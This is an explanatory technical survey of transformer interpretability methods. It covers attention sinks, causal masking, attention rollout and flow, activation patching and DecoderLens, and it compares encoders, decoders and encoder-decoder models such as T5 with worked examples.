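Researchers still disagree about what attention sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations. A sink may be a null position for heads with nothing to attend to, or a place where the model stores information for later use.

Attention sinks seem to store little information about the text. In the three decoders that *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* examined, a probe for the text's topic did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention. The positions where it succeeded received about a thousandth as much. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the sink's value vectors vary much less than those of other tokens, which limits how much information about the text they can carry.

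A constant vector can still be useful. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a two-layer model in which every token after a separator attends to the separator, which is the sink, and receives the same vector from it. The second layer uses that vector as a tag, averaging the tagged tokens and ignoring the rest. This shows that a model could use a sink in this way even though the sink contains no information about the text. A failed topic probe at the sink would not rule it out, because the useful information is which tokens received the tag, and that is found at the tagged positions.

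### The gap for T5

There is little evidence on T5. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies, and its account of language models covers encoders like BERT, decoders, mixture-of-experts models and multimodal models, but has no category for encoder-decoders. The closest result is in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), which reports that about 83% of cross-attention in NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder translation model, goes to the token that ends the source sentence. T5's inputs end with a similar token.

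T5 has no query biases and no position vectors, so GPT-2's circuit cannot exist in it. Its encoder has no causal mask, so the first token is not the only one visible to all the others. When Gu and colleagues trained small decoders with a fully visible prefix, sinks appeared among the prefix tokens instead of only at the first. T5's decoder does have a causal mask, but cross-attention brings the input text into its first position, which should make that position vary more than it does in Llama. Since T5 is pre-norm, massive activations are possible in both the encoder and the decoder. Someone who wants to interpret T5's attention maps should first measure where sinks and massive activations occur, if they do.

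### Reading a map that contains a sink

Suppose an attention head processing "party" assigns a weight of 0.80 to the separator, 0.15 to "inviting" and a combined 0.05 to the other words. The large weight on the separator mostly indicates that the head has little to add at this position, not that the separator is important to the meaning of "party".

Deleting the separator's column and rescaling the remaining weights creates a new error. The weight on "inviting" rises to 0.75, so the head appears to focus strongly on one word when it actually contributes very little. Multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed vector avoids both mistakes. If that length is 0.1 for the separator and 2 for "inviting", their contributions are 0.08 and 0.30. "Inviting" contributes more than the separator, but both contributions are small compared with the residual vector, which might have a length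 of 15.

Masking out an attention sink forces the softmax to redistribute its weight to the other tokens, which in this example makes their contributions five times larger. A large change in the output would therefore be weak evidence about the sink's own contribution. Setting the sink's value vector to zero removes only that contribution and leaves the head's other attention weights unchanged. Replacing the vector with its average over many texts disrupts the model even less, because it keeps any constant bias or tag that later layers rely on.

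Attention maps averaged over heads and layers are the hardest to interpret. In the middle layers of BERT and most layers of GPT-2 small, over half of the averaged attention goes to the sink, which alone can make the maps of two unrelated sentences look alike.

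## Attention masks and the direction of information flow

In GPT-2 and T5's decoder, a causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones, while BERT and T5's encoder have no such restriction. This difference affects probing, activation patching, and methods that trace attention back to the input.

### What a vector can contain

In the sentences "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", only the last word shows whether "bank" means the side of a river or a business. In GPT-2, the vector at "bank" is the same in both sentences at every layer, as is the vector at "was", because the causal mask keeps both positions from attending to the last word. In BERT, the two vectors at "bank" start out the same but can differ after the first attention block.

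Decoders use this property to generate text efficiently. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the text grows, so the model can store them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists this technique among the structural differences between decoders and encoders. The same property means that one run of GPT-2 over a text also yields the vectors for every prefix of that text, whereas BERT needs a new run for each prefix.

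A probe works on a single vector, so in a sequence model the researcher has to choose which position to take it from, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. In BERT, a probe for the sense of "bank" can use the vector at the word itself, which can include information from the words on both sides. In GPT-2, the vector at "bank" can include information only from that word and the ones before it. If "bank" means the business in 80% of the test examples and the earlier words give no clue, the probe can't be expected to do better than 80%. This would not show that GPT-2 fails to resolve the ambiguity, since it may do so at a later position, such as "steep" in "The bank was steep."

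A probe at GPT-2's last word may succeed just by detecting "steep", whether or not the model has connected that word to "bank". Another option is to give GPT-2 the sentence twice and probe the second "bank", which can draw on the whole first copy. But repeated sentences are unusual input, and the model may process them differently.

In BERT, a successful probe is weak evidence of where the model computed the information. The vector at "was" can also contain the sense of "bank", and a probe at "bank" may be detecting a trace of the word "steep" rather than a resolved meaning. Testing the probe on clue words absent from its training data helps show which of the two it is detecting. Probing can work even though context makes up a small share of BERT's vectors on average, because a probe can use a consistent direction even when the component along it is small.

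### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention from a late layer back to the input words. Both average a layer's attention weights over its heads to get a matrix $W_\ell$, and both represent the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix $I$ with a weight of one half. Attention rollout then multiplies the layers together:

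$$A_\ell=\tfrac12W_\ell+\tfrac12I,\qquad \mathrm{Rollout}=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of input token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$. Each route between the two contributes the product of its weights, and the entry is the sum of these products.

Suppose there are three tokens, and each attends equally to every token it can see. Without a mask and with a causal mask, the matrix for one layer is

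$$A_{\text{no mask}}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&\tfrac16&\tfrac16\\[2pt]\tfrac16&\tfrac23&\tfrac16\\[2pt]\tfrac16&\tfrac16&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_{\text{causal}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac34&0\\[2pt]\tfrac16&\tfrac16&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}$$

The last rows are identical, so after one layer the mask makes no difference to the third token. For two layers we square each matrix, and the last rows become

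$$\text{no mask: }\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac12\right)\qquad\text{causal: }\left(\tfrac{23}{72},\ \tfrac{17}{72},\ \tfrac{32}{72}\right)$$

Under the causal mask, the first token now has about a third more influence than the second, although no head prefers it. By the second layer, the vector at token 2 already contains some of token 1, but the vector at token 1 contains nothing of token 2. More layers increase the tilt:

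| Share in the third token's vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, either mask | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Two layers, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two layers, causal | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Twelve layers, no mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Twelve layers, causal | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Rollout without a mask is also flawed, because after twelve layers of uniform attention it no longer distinguishes the tokens. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this over-mixing to stirring paint until only one colour is left. Residual connections slow the mixing.

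Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow that can pass from an input token to the final vector. A single route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. In the two-layer example, the flows from the three tokens to the third position are 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00 without a mask, and 0.50, 0.33 and 0.67 with a causal mask.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer classifier that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should be singular. They compared each token's score with the effect on the prediction of replacing that token with "UNK". In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a small BERT variant fine-tuned on film reviews, where they compared the scores with gradients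 instead, no method exceeded 0.14.

The classifier was built from GPT-2's blocks but had no causal mask, so these results do not carry over to GPT-2 itself. Abnar and Zuidema expected both methods to favour the first tokens in a decoder. They recommended normalising by the receptive field, the set of positions that a token can attend to, but did not test this correction.

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) correct attention flow for bias between positions. They require every token to score $c$, regardless of position, when every attention weight equals $c$, so they divide each token's flow by a correction. But the divisor in the paper, $1+(O-(n-m))-m$, simplifies to $1+O-n$, where $O$ is the number of tokens in the sequence, $n$ is the position the model is predicting and $m$ is the token being scored. This divisor is the same for every $m$,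 so it cannot remove a bias between positions, and it is probably a misprint. Dividing by $n-m$ would meet the requirement in a model with at least two layers.

### How depth favours the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the tilt towards the first token becomes total in the limit. Their model has only attention, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, and its weight matrices are bounded. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ at position $i$ after $t$ layers, then for every token after the first

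$$P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\big(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^t$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are positive constants. Every share except the first token's shrinks exponentially with depth. The proof relies on the fact that softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so some influence from the first token always gets through.

Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence of influence but does not change where it ends. If the input is fully visible and only the output is causally masked, as in the single-stack design that Raffel and colleagues describe, influence converges on the whole input, and every input token still has some influence. Wu and colleagues suggest that this explains where attention sinks form.

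They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight. Deeper networks favoured early positions more, even when the training data favoured none. In a second experiment, where the answer was always at the start or the end, a causal network without position encoding learned to favour only the start. The mask thus provides some information about order, but it doesn't replace a position encoding.

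Trained decoders do not behave as the theorem predicts, because later tokens keep much of their influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore put the residual connection back, with a weight $\lambda_t$ for attention that can vary between layers:

$$R_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t\,A_t$$

Here $A_t$ is the attention matrix alone. Later tokens keep some influence if the weights $\lambda_t$ have a finite sum over infinitely many layers, but if the sum is infinite, influence converges on the first token even with a residual connection. Rollout gives every layer a weight of one half, so its sum is infinite, which is why the first token reached 94% in the twelve-layer example.

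To measure the weight in real models, Herasimchyk and colleagues compare the size of the stream before and after each attention block with the size of what the block adds:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X_t\rVert+\lVert \mathrm{Attn}_t\rVert-\lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t\rVert}$$

The placement of normalisation therefore matters too. For a rough calculation, we can ignore the feed-forward blocks and assume that each attention block adds an independent vector as long as the embedding. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream then grows, so the weight falls from 0.5 at the first block to 0.16 at the twelfth. In a post-norm model, the weight stays at 0.5 if we measure the sum before normalising it. By this calculation, GPT-1 should tilt towards the first token more than GPT-2 does, though trained updates are neither independent nor equally long.

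The theory fits real decoders well when it uses measured weights. Herasimchyk's team calculated the distance between the theory's predictions and the average gradient at each position, with 0 being a perfect match. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed weight of one half, and 0.09 for the measured weights. The influence profiles were often U-shaped, with tokens at the beginning and end of a text having more influence than those in the middle. The causal mask favours early tokens, while the residual connection and the position encodings the team studied favour recent ones.

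Language models also tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text, and researchers disagree about whether the architecture causes this. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports that the U-shape, with the middle weakest, exists before training and persists through the first 100 training steps of a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the effect to training data that requires a mixture of long-range and short-range recall, although it also finds that causal processing favors early items and that a bidirectional encoder reduces position bias. In Wu's small networks, the U-shape in accuracy appeared only when the training answers were concentrated at both ends. The two sides partly measure different things, since a position can have little influence on average and still supply the answer when the answer is there.

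### Testing the scores by replacing tokens

A method can predict the average influence of each position and still miss the word that mattered in a particular prompt. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested rollout and flow on individual prompts in three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with up to 4 billion parameters. Some prompts listed records such as "river: M" and asked for one value, and others asked a question about a Wikipedia paragraph. For each of 12 tokens per prompt, they swapped in another token of the same kind, measured how much the support for the answer changed, and averaged the results over two different replacements.

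The table shows the average rank correlation between these effects and each score. RIFT is the team's own method, and "closeness" simply scores tokens by how near they are to the answer:

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Combine two records | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
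| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Those rankings did not help explain the models' answers, because anyone could have produced them without running the models.

Jin and colleagues explain this by counting routes. Under a causal mask, a route can stay at its position or move to a later one at each layer. From token $s$ to token $t$ through $L$ layers, this gives

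$$N(s,t)=\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

routes. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes from the previous token but about $3\times10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. If all links were equally strong, rollout would be proportional to this number, and flow would be proportional to $t-s+1$. Real links are not equally strong, but early tokens still gain from having so many weak routes.

RIFT scores only the best route. It treats each weight $c$ in the matrices $A_\ell$ as having a resistance of $1/c$, adds up the resistances along a route, and takes the inverse of the smallest total:

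$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s)=\Big(\min_{\text{routes}}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1{c_\ell}\Big)^{-1}$$

In the three-token causal example, the best route from token 1 to token 3 has resistance $1+6=7$, and the best route from token 2 has resistance $\tfrac43+6\approx7.33$. The two tokens score 0.143 and 0.136, so the tilt nearly disappears. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. Rollout, flow and closeness did so in at most 13.

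The best route from the word that held the answer nearly always stayed at that word's position for many layers, then jumped once to the last position and remained there. On the artificial prompts, the jump in the smaller Qwen3 models was usually at layer 20 of 28. This might be where the model reads the answer, but the team has not checked by intervening on that layer.

The study covers prompts of at most 307 tokens and answers of one token. It did not test rollout or flow with a correction for position, so Abnar and Zuidema's proposal is still open. The results are also compatible with those of Herasimchyk's team. In Jin's prompts, the important word could be almost anywhere, so even an accurate average profile would have helped little in finding it.

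### Patching in a decoder

In GPT-2, changing an activation at one position can affect only that position and later ones. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a pair of prompts that shows how useful this is. Both begin with Matthew and Robert having fun at the school. One continues "Robert gave a ring to" and the other "Matthew gave a ring to", so the correct next words are "Matthew" and "Robert" respectively.

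If each name is one token, the prompts have 19 tokens and differ only at the fifteenth. In GPT-2, every activation at the first 14 positions is the same in both runs, so copying one from one run to the other does nothing, which leaves only five positions to search. In a bidirectional model, the different name can change the activations at all 19 positions after the first attention block.

Information can only move forwards between those five positions. By Jin's formula, a 12-layer decoder has 1,365 possible routes from token 15 to token 19. A 12-layer encoder would have $19^{11}$, or about 116 trillion, because a route can pass through any of the 19 positions after each of the first 11 layers. Most of these routes carry almost no information, but the mask doesn't rule them out in advance.

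Researchers traced GPT-2 small's circuit for this task with path patching, which changes only the signal from one component to another. Some heads at the last position suppress the repeated name, and later heads there copy the other name to the output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) cautions that patching a single site does not generally show whether the measured effect would hold if the rest of the model were in a different state. In a direct test of the link between these two groups of heads, the effect largely held, changing by a median of 2.62% of its typical size when the copying head's output was held fixed.

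The results also depend on how the researcher alters the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that swapping a name identified the same five helpful heads in GPT-2 small under three measures of the output. When random noise was added to the input instead, the heads identified varied with the measure. When the measure was the probability of the correct name, two of the five heads dropped out and a new one appeared.

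Noise is standard in causal tracing, a form of patching that locates factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes the steps. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", runs the model up to some layer, restores the original vector at one position, and lets the remaining layers run. The score is the rise in the probability of the correct answer:

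$$p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{noise, one vector restored})-p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{noise})$$

In decoders, restoring the subject's last token in the early and middle layers has a large effect. The causal mask may explain this, because "Tower" is the first position that can attend to the whole name.

### Patching in bidirectional models

That explanation can be tested on a model without a causal mask, where "Eiffel" could hold the full name just as well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps and let every token attend to every other. Their mask and objective are closer to BERT's than to GPT-2's. Both models had the same early site as the decoders, at the last subject token and mainly in the feed-forward blocks. All the models also had a later site at the answer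 position, where attention dominated.

Dream started from the weights of Qwen, a decoder, and may have inherited the site. LLaDA did not start from a decoder, so it is stronger evidence that the causal mask is not the whole explanation.

An earlier study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), compared masked and autoregressive language models directly by intervening on neurons to find those that track subject-verb agreement. It found two distinct patterns across the layers, regardless of architecture. Languages shared these neurons in the autoregressive models. The study examined the roles of neurons and layers, not positions, so the masked models' lack of a left-to-right order was less of a problem.

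Circuit studies that trace BERT position by position seem to be rare. They are possible without a causal mask, because information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A patch to the vector at "bank" just before BERT's last layer can reach other positions only through that layer's attention block, so its effect is easy to follow. A patch in layer 2 is harder to follow because its effect can spread through the whole sentence and back to "bank" in later layers.

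Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions, which can remove some of these routes. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) describes it as a way to find where critical information flows from. If a researcher blocks the last token's attention to the subject in GPT-2, only the tokens between the two can still relay the information. In BERT, any other token can relay it, so blocking one link leaves many more indirect routes open.

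### A prediction for every prefix

Progressive Inference, the word-scoring method of Kariyappa and colleagues, also depends on the causal mask. Its single-run version can only compare prefixes, so in "The bank was steep" it compares "The bank was" with the full sentence but never tests "steep" without "bank".

The version with several runs covers more combinations of words by hiding some words and taking a prediction at each remaining position. For a text of six words with the second hidden, one run gives predictions for the word sets {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Ordinary Kernel SHAP would get only the last of these from the same run. The method chooses which words to hide so that the sets approximate the mixture SHAP requires, and corrects the remaining mismatch with weights.

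The test used GPT-2 and Llama 2, fine-tuned for each of seven classification tasks, and restored the most relevant words or sentences first. On five of the seven tasks, the single-run version beat the other methods that need at most one extra pass. The version with several runs did best on all seven.

### Matched encoders and decoders

A fair measurement of the mask's effect requires comparing models trained with different masks from the start. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) explains why simply switching off the mask in a trained GPT doesn't work. During training, a decoder's queries are matched only with keys from the same or earlier positions, so removing the mask would introduce positional relations that were absent from training.

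Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) released the Ettin suite in *Seq vs Seq*, pairing encoders with decoders at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers, follow ModernBERT's design and train on the same data, about 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in the mask and the training objective. The 150-million-parameter models have 22 layers and the same width and number of heads as BERT-base and GPT-2 small. No Ettin model is post-norm, so the suite avoids the main complication in comparing BERT with GPT-2.

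The 150-million-parameter encoder outperformed the 400-million-parameter decoder on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, by 89.2 to 88.2. The decoders did better on average at generative tasks, but at 400 million parameters the encoder scored higher on a set of science questions, with 35.6 to the decoder's 33.6.

Weller and colleagues also continued training each finished model for 50 billion tokens with the other model's mask and objective, but this did not close the gap. A decoder retrained as an encoder still did worse than the original encoder on MNLI and document retrieval. The converted models predict a masked word from the vector at the position before it, so researchers using a logit lens on intermediate layers would need to apply it at that position rather than at the mask token.

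Ettin does not separate the effect of the mask from that of the objective, because the two models in each pair differ in both. It could still help answer several of the questions above. Researchers could compare how well a probe detects the sense of "bank" in each model of a pair, or test whether causal tracing finds the same site in both. They could also track these properties through training, since the suite includes the order of the training data and 236 checkpoints for each model.

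There seems to be little interpretability work on Ettin so far. The paper's case study examines which pronouns the models choose in sentences about people's occupations, using a set balanced between male and female stereotypes. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did, and both favoured male pronouns over female ones. The study measured outputs, not internal activations. Part of the difference between encoders and decoders could come from the test, which had to differ between the two families. The encoders filled in a masked pronoun, while for the decoders the researchers compared the probabilities of whole sentences.

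## Explaining models with a separate encoder and decoder

T5 bases each prediction on two texts, the source text that the encoder processes and the output that the decoder has generated so far, whereas GPT-2 uses only one. The decoder works much like GPT-2, so most of the difficulty in explaining a T5 prediction is tracing the decoder's output back into the encoder.

### Tracing one output token

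In T5's training example, the encoder receives "Thank you", a placeholder, "me to your party", a second placeholder and "week". Suppose the decoder has written the first placeholder and "for", and its next token is "inviting". In T5-base, the decoder's residual stream at "for", just before the final normalisation, is

$$h=x_{\text{for}}+\sum_{l=1}^{12}\big(s_l+c_l+f_l\big)$$

where $s_l$, $c_l$ and $f_l$ are the outputs of self-attention, cross-attention and the feed-forward block in layer $l$. Self-attention draws on the earlier output tokens. Cross-attention draws on the source:

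$$c_l=\sum_j\sum_h\alpha^{h}_{l,j}\;e_j\,W^{h}_{V,l}\,W^{h}_{O,l}$$

Here $e_j$ is the encoder's final vector at source position $j$, and $\alpha^h_{l,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it.

The word "party" can influence "inviting" by several routes. Cross-attention at "for" can use the encoder's vector at "party", or its vector at "me", which also contains information from "party". Cross-attention can also bring this information into the decoder one position earlier, at the placeholder, and self-attention in a later layer can carry it to "for". Because self-attention also transmits source information, totaling the outputs of each kind of attention does not separate the source's influence from that of the prefix (the output written so far).

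No residual path connects the encoder to the decoder. The encoder's residual stream ends at its final RMSNorm, and the decoder starts a new one from the embeddings of its own tokens. The encoder's and decoder's texts usually differ in length, so there is no natural decoder position at which to add an encoder vector. The encoder's output enters the decoder only as keys and values, which each decoder layer computes with its own matrices. According to *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023), the logit lens works only on the decoder because this residual path is missing.

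| Method | What happens at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Stops, because encoder vectors never go to the unembedding |
| Direct logit attribution | Can credit encoder positions through $c_l$, but not encoder layers or source words |
| Attention rollout | Needs a new rule, because the cross-attention matrix is not square |
| Gradients and LRP | Continue backwards through cross-attention |
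| Word removal | Unaffected, since it needs only inputs and outputs |
| Activation patching | Works, but a patched encoder output affects every decoding step |

### DecoderLens

DecoderLens uses the entire decoder to express what an intermediate encoder layer contains. The researcher runs the encoder up to layer $i$, applies the encoder's own final normalisation $f$ to the vectors at all source positions, and lets the decoder generate text from the result:

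$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w,i)=\mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}_i(w))\big)$$

Nothing needs training, and the result is a complete answer instead of a list of likely tokens.

The normalisation is essential because T5's cross-attention normalises the decoder's stream before computing queries but does not normalise the encoder's output. Vectors at the wrong scale would change both where the heads attend and how much they add to the stream. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder for speech recognition. Without the final normalisation, Whisper's decoder struggled to produce coherent text.

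Langedijk's team first asked three Flan-T5 models, with 0.78, 3.0 and 11.3 billion parameters and 24 encoder layers each, for the capitals of all 193 member states of the United Nations. Every model gave more correct answers from some intermediate layer than from the top one when the questions were capitalised normally, but the top layer was always best when they were in lowercase. The tokenizer splits 188 of the 193 country names into several pieces when they are lowercase, but only 87 when capitalised. The researchers suggest that the encoder has to assemble a split name before it can retrieve the capital.

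The middle-sized model's answers for Colombia show how unsteady the progress can be:

| Encoder layer | Answer to "What is the capital of Colombia?" |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

Langedijk and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in its middle layers than at the top. I think the lens results support only a weaker claim, that the decoder can answer from layer 12. The encoder may not yet represent "Bogotá" there, because the decoder has billions of parameters of its own in the larger models and may store the capitals itself. Layer 12 would then only have to represent that the question is about Colombia.

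### What a fluent decoder supplies

The decoder's contribution is easier to see in a small model trained only on logic puzzles. The model had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and it learned to find truth values that satisfy a formula with up to five variables. Each variable in an answer can be true, false or absent, so there are $3^5-1=242$ possible well-formed answers. On average, 29% of them are correct for a given formula.

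With the lens, the decoder produced well-formed answers from nearly every encoder layer, but those from the embeddings and the first two layers were correct less than 29% of the time and often included variables that were not in the formula. When Langedijk's team gave the decoder random noise in place of an encoding, it still wrote variables and truth values in the right order, so the form of an answer is not evidence about the encoder.

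The later layers did better than chance. Layer 3 could solve simple lists of conditions such as "a and not b", but it failed on exclusive or, which requires exactly one of two parts to be true. Given "not d, exclusive or, not a", it set both variables to false, as if each condition stood alone. On formulas of this kind, it solved at least one part in isolation in 87% of cases. Layer 4 solved the example by making only one of the two variables false. The errors depend on the formula, so noise could not produce this pattern.

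Translation has no comparable chance level. The team applied the lens to a 600-million-parameter version of the translation model NLLB, using 1,012 sentences. One English sentence stated that Siminoff had appeared on the shopping channel QVC in late 2017. From encoder layer 1, the decoder produced a fluent French sentence about pausing a conversation on television, related to the source only by topic. From layer 4, it produced a sentence about a television channel being put up for sale. The name and the main event were correct from layer 5 onward, and "late" appeared at layer 11.

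Translation quality rose quickly halfway through the encoder when the target was English, French, Italian or Dutch, but not when it was Xhosa or Zulu. This may be because a decoder with less training in Zulu is worse at translating from unfinished encodings, rather than because the encoder takes more layers to process the English sentence when the target is Zulu.

In the 24-layer version of Whisper, the decoder produced empty transcripts from each of the first seven encoder layers. For a recording about turning off gadgets "not in use", its transcript from layer 12 was a sentence about being a fan of a channel. The transcript from layer 15 was almost complete but had "not news" instead of "not in use", and the transcript from layer 21 had the correct phrase. Across nine languages, information needed for transcription became usable in earlier layers than information needed for translation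 into English.

DecoderLens experiments therefore need controls. Giving the decoder random noise or the encoding of an unrelated sentence shows what it writes without relevant information from the encoder. In the capitals example, a researcher could also give it the encoding of a sentence that mentions Colombia without asking about its capital. Even with these controls, a failure at an early layer remains ambiguous, because the encoder may represent the information in directions that the decoder has not learned to use. A learned map, as in the tuned lens, could reduce this problem, but Langedijk's team did not try one.

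Some apparent knowledge of language can also come from the encoder. Glazer's team made 700 synthetic recordings in which a similar-sounding word would fit better than the one spoken, such as "white lice" instead of the expected "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Interventions on these cases showed that the preference for the plausible word arises inside the encoder and can override the sound.

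### Relevance matrices for two stacks

DecoderLens describes an encoder layer but gives no scores to source words. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the idea behind attention rollout to models with cross-attention. Their method keeps three matrices:

- $R^{ee}$ scores source tokens for each encoder position and starts as the identity.
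- $R^{dd}$ scores output tokens for each decoder position and also starts as the identity.
- $R^{de}$ scores source tokens for each decoder position and starts at zero.

A fourth matrix would be pointless because the encoder never receives anything from the decoder.

For every attention block, the method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output being explained. It drops negative products and averages over heads:

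$$\bar A=\mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big]$$

The updates then follow the model from the bottom up. Encoder self-attention changes the first matrix, and decoder self-attention changes the other two:

$$R^{ee}\leftarrow R^{ee}+\bar A R^{ee},\qquad R^{dd}\leftarrow R^{dd}+\bar A R^{dd},\qquad R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+\bar A R^{de}$$

The last of these moves source relevance between decoder positions, as when "for" attends to the placeholder. Cross-attention adds new source relevance:

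$$R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+\big(\bar R^{dd}\big)^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ee}$$

To get $\bar R$, the method subtracts the identity matrix from $R$, rescales each row to sum to one and adds the identity matrix back. This gives a token and its context equal weight. The explanation of an output is the row of $R^{de}$ for the position where the model predicted it.

Consider a model with one encoder layer and one decoder layer, the source tokens "me" and "party", and the decoder positions placeholder and "for". We want to explain the token predicted at "for". Suppose the gradient-weighted attention maps are

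$$\bar A_{\text{enc}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A_{\text{dec}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A_{\text{cross}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The placeholder's rows in the decoder maps are zero because, with only one decoder layer, nothing computed there can affect the prediction at "for". The normalised matrices are

$$\bar R^{ee}=\begin{pmatrix}1.75&0.25\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar R^{dd}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

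Multiplying the cross-attention row for "for" by $\bar R^{ee}$ gives 0.375 for "me" and 0.625 for "party". Cross-attention alone would have split the credit 20 to 80, so the encoder's mixing shifts credit toward "me". The factor from $\bar R^{dd}$ raises the scores to 0.47 and 0.78 without changing their ratio.

However, the transpose in the published rule also gives the placeholder scores of 0.28 and 0.47, although its cross-attention was zero. The transpose passes relevance from "for" back to the placeholder, but a causal mask prevents information from flowing from a later position to an earlier one. In a deeper decoder, "for" would attend to the placeholder in the next layer and receive part of this misplaced score. The simplest fix for T5 would be to drop $\bar R^{dd}$ from the cross-attention rule, since the self-attention update already moves source relevance forwards.

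The problem didn't arise in Chefer's encoder-decoder test because it used DETR, an object detector whose decoder has no causal mask. Each decoder position stands for a possible object, and the researchers used its relevance scores to outline that object. On 5,000 photographs, the method's average precision, a standard measure of overlap with the true outlines, was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the best earlier method, 5.6 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. Using only the new cross-attention map in the update, without either self-attention matrix, lowered the score to 11.5. These results support the general approach, but the researchers didn't test a model that writes text one token at a time.

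### Dividing credit between source and output

Chefer's method ranks the source words but doesn't show how much the model relied on the source as a whole. $R^{dd}$ starts with ones on its diagonal and $R^{de}$ starts with zeros, so their totals are not comparable. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, which estimates how much each prediction relies on the source and how much on the preceding target words.

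It extends ALTI, the distance-based method for encoders. At each cross-attention block, ALTI+ writes the output $y$ as a sum of one vector $T_j$ for each encoder position, one for the residual connection, and a bias. The share of each vector is

$$c_j=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-T_j\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-T_k\rVert_1\big)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The residual connection carries what self-attention collected from the output prefix, so the method divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens. If $P_l$ holds the prefix shares in layer $l$, $S_l$ the shares of the encoder positions, and $C$ the shares of the source words in the encoder's output, then source relevance accumulates as

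$$R_l=P_l\,R_{l-1}+S_l\,C$$

For each prediction, the shares of all source words and prefix tokens add up to 100%.

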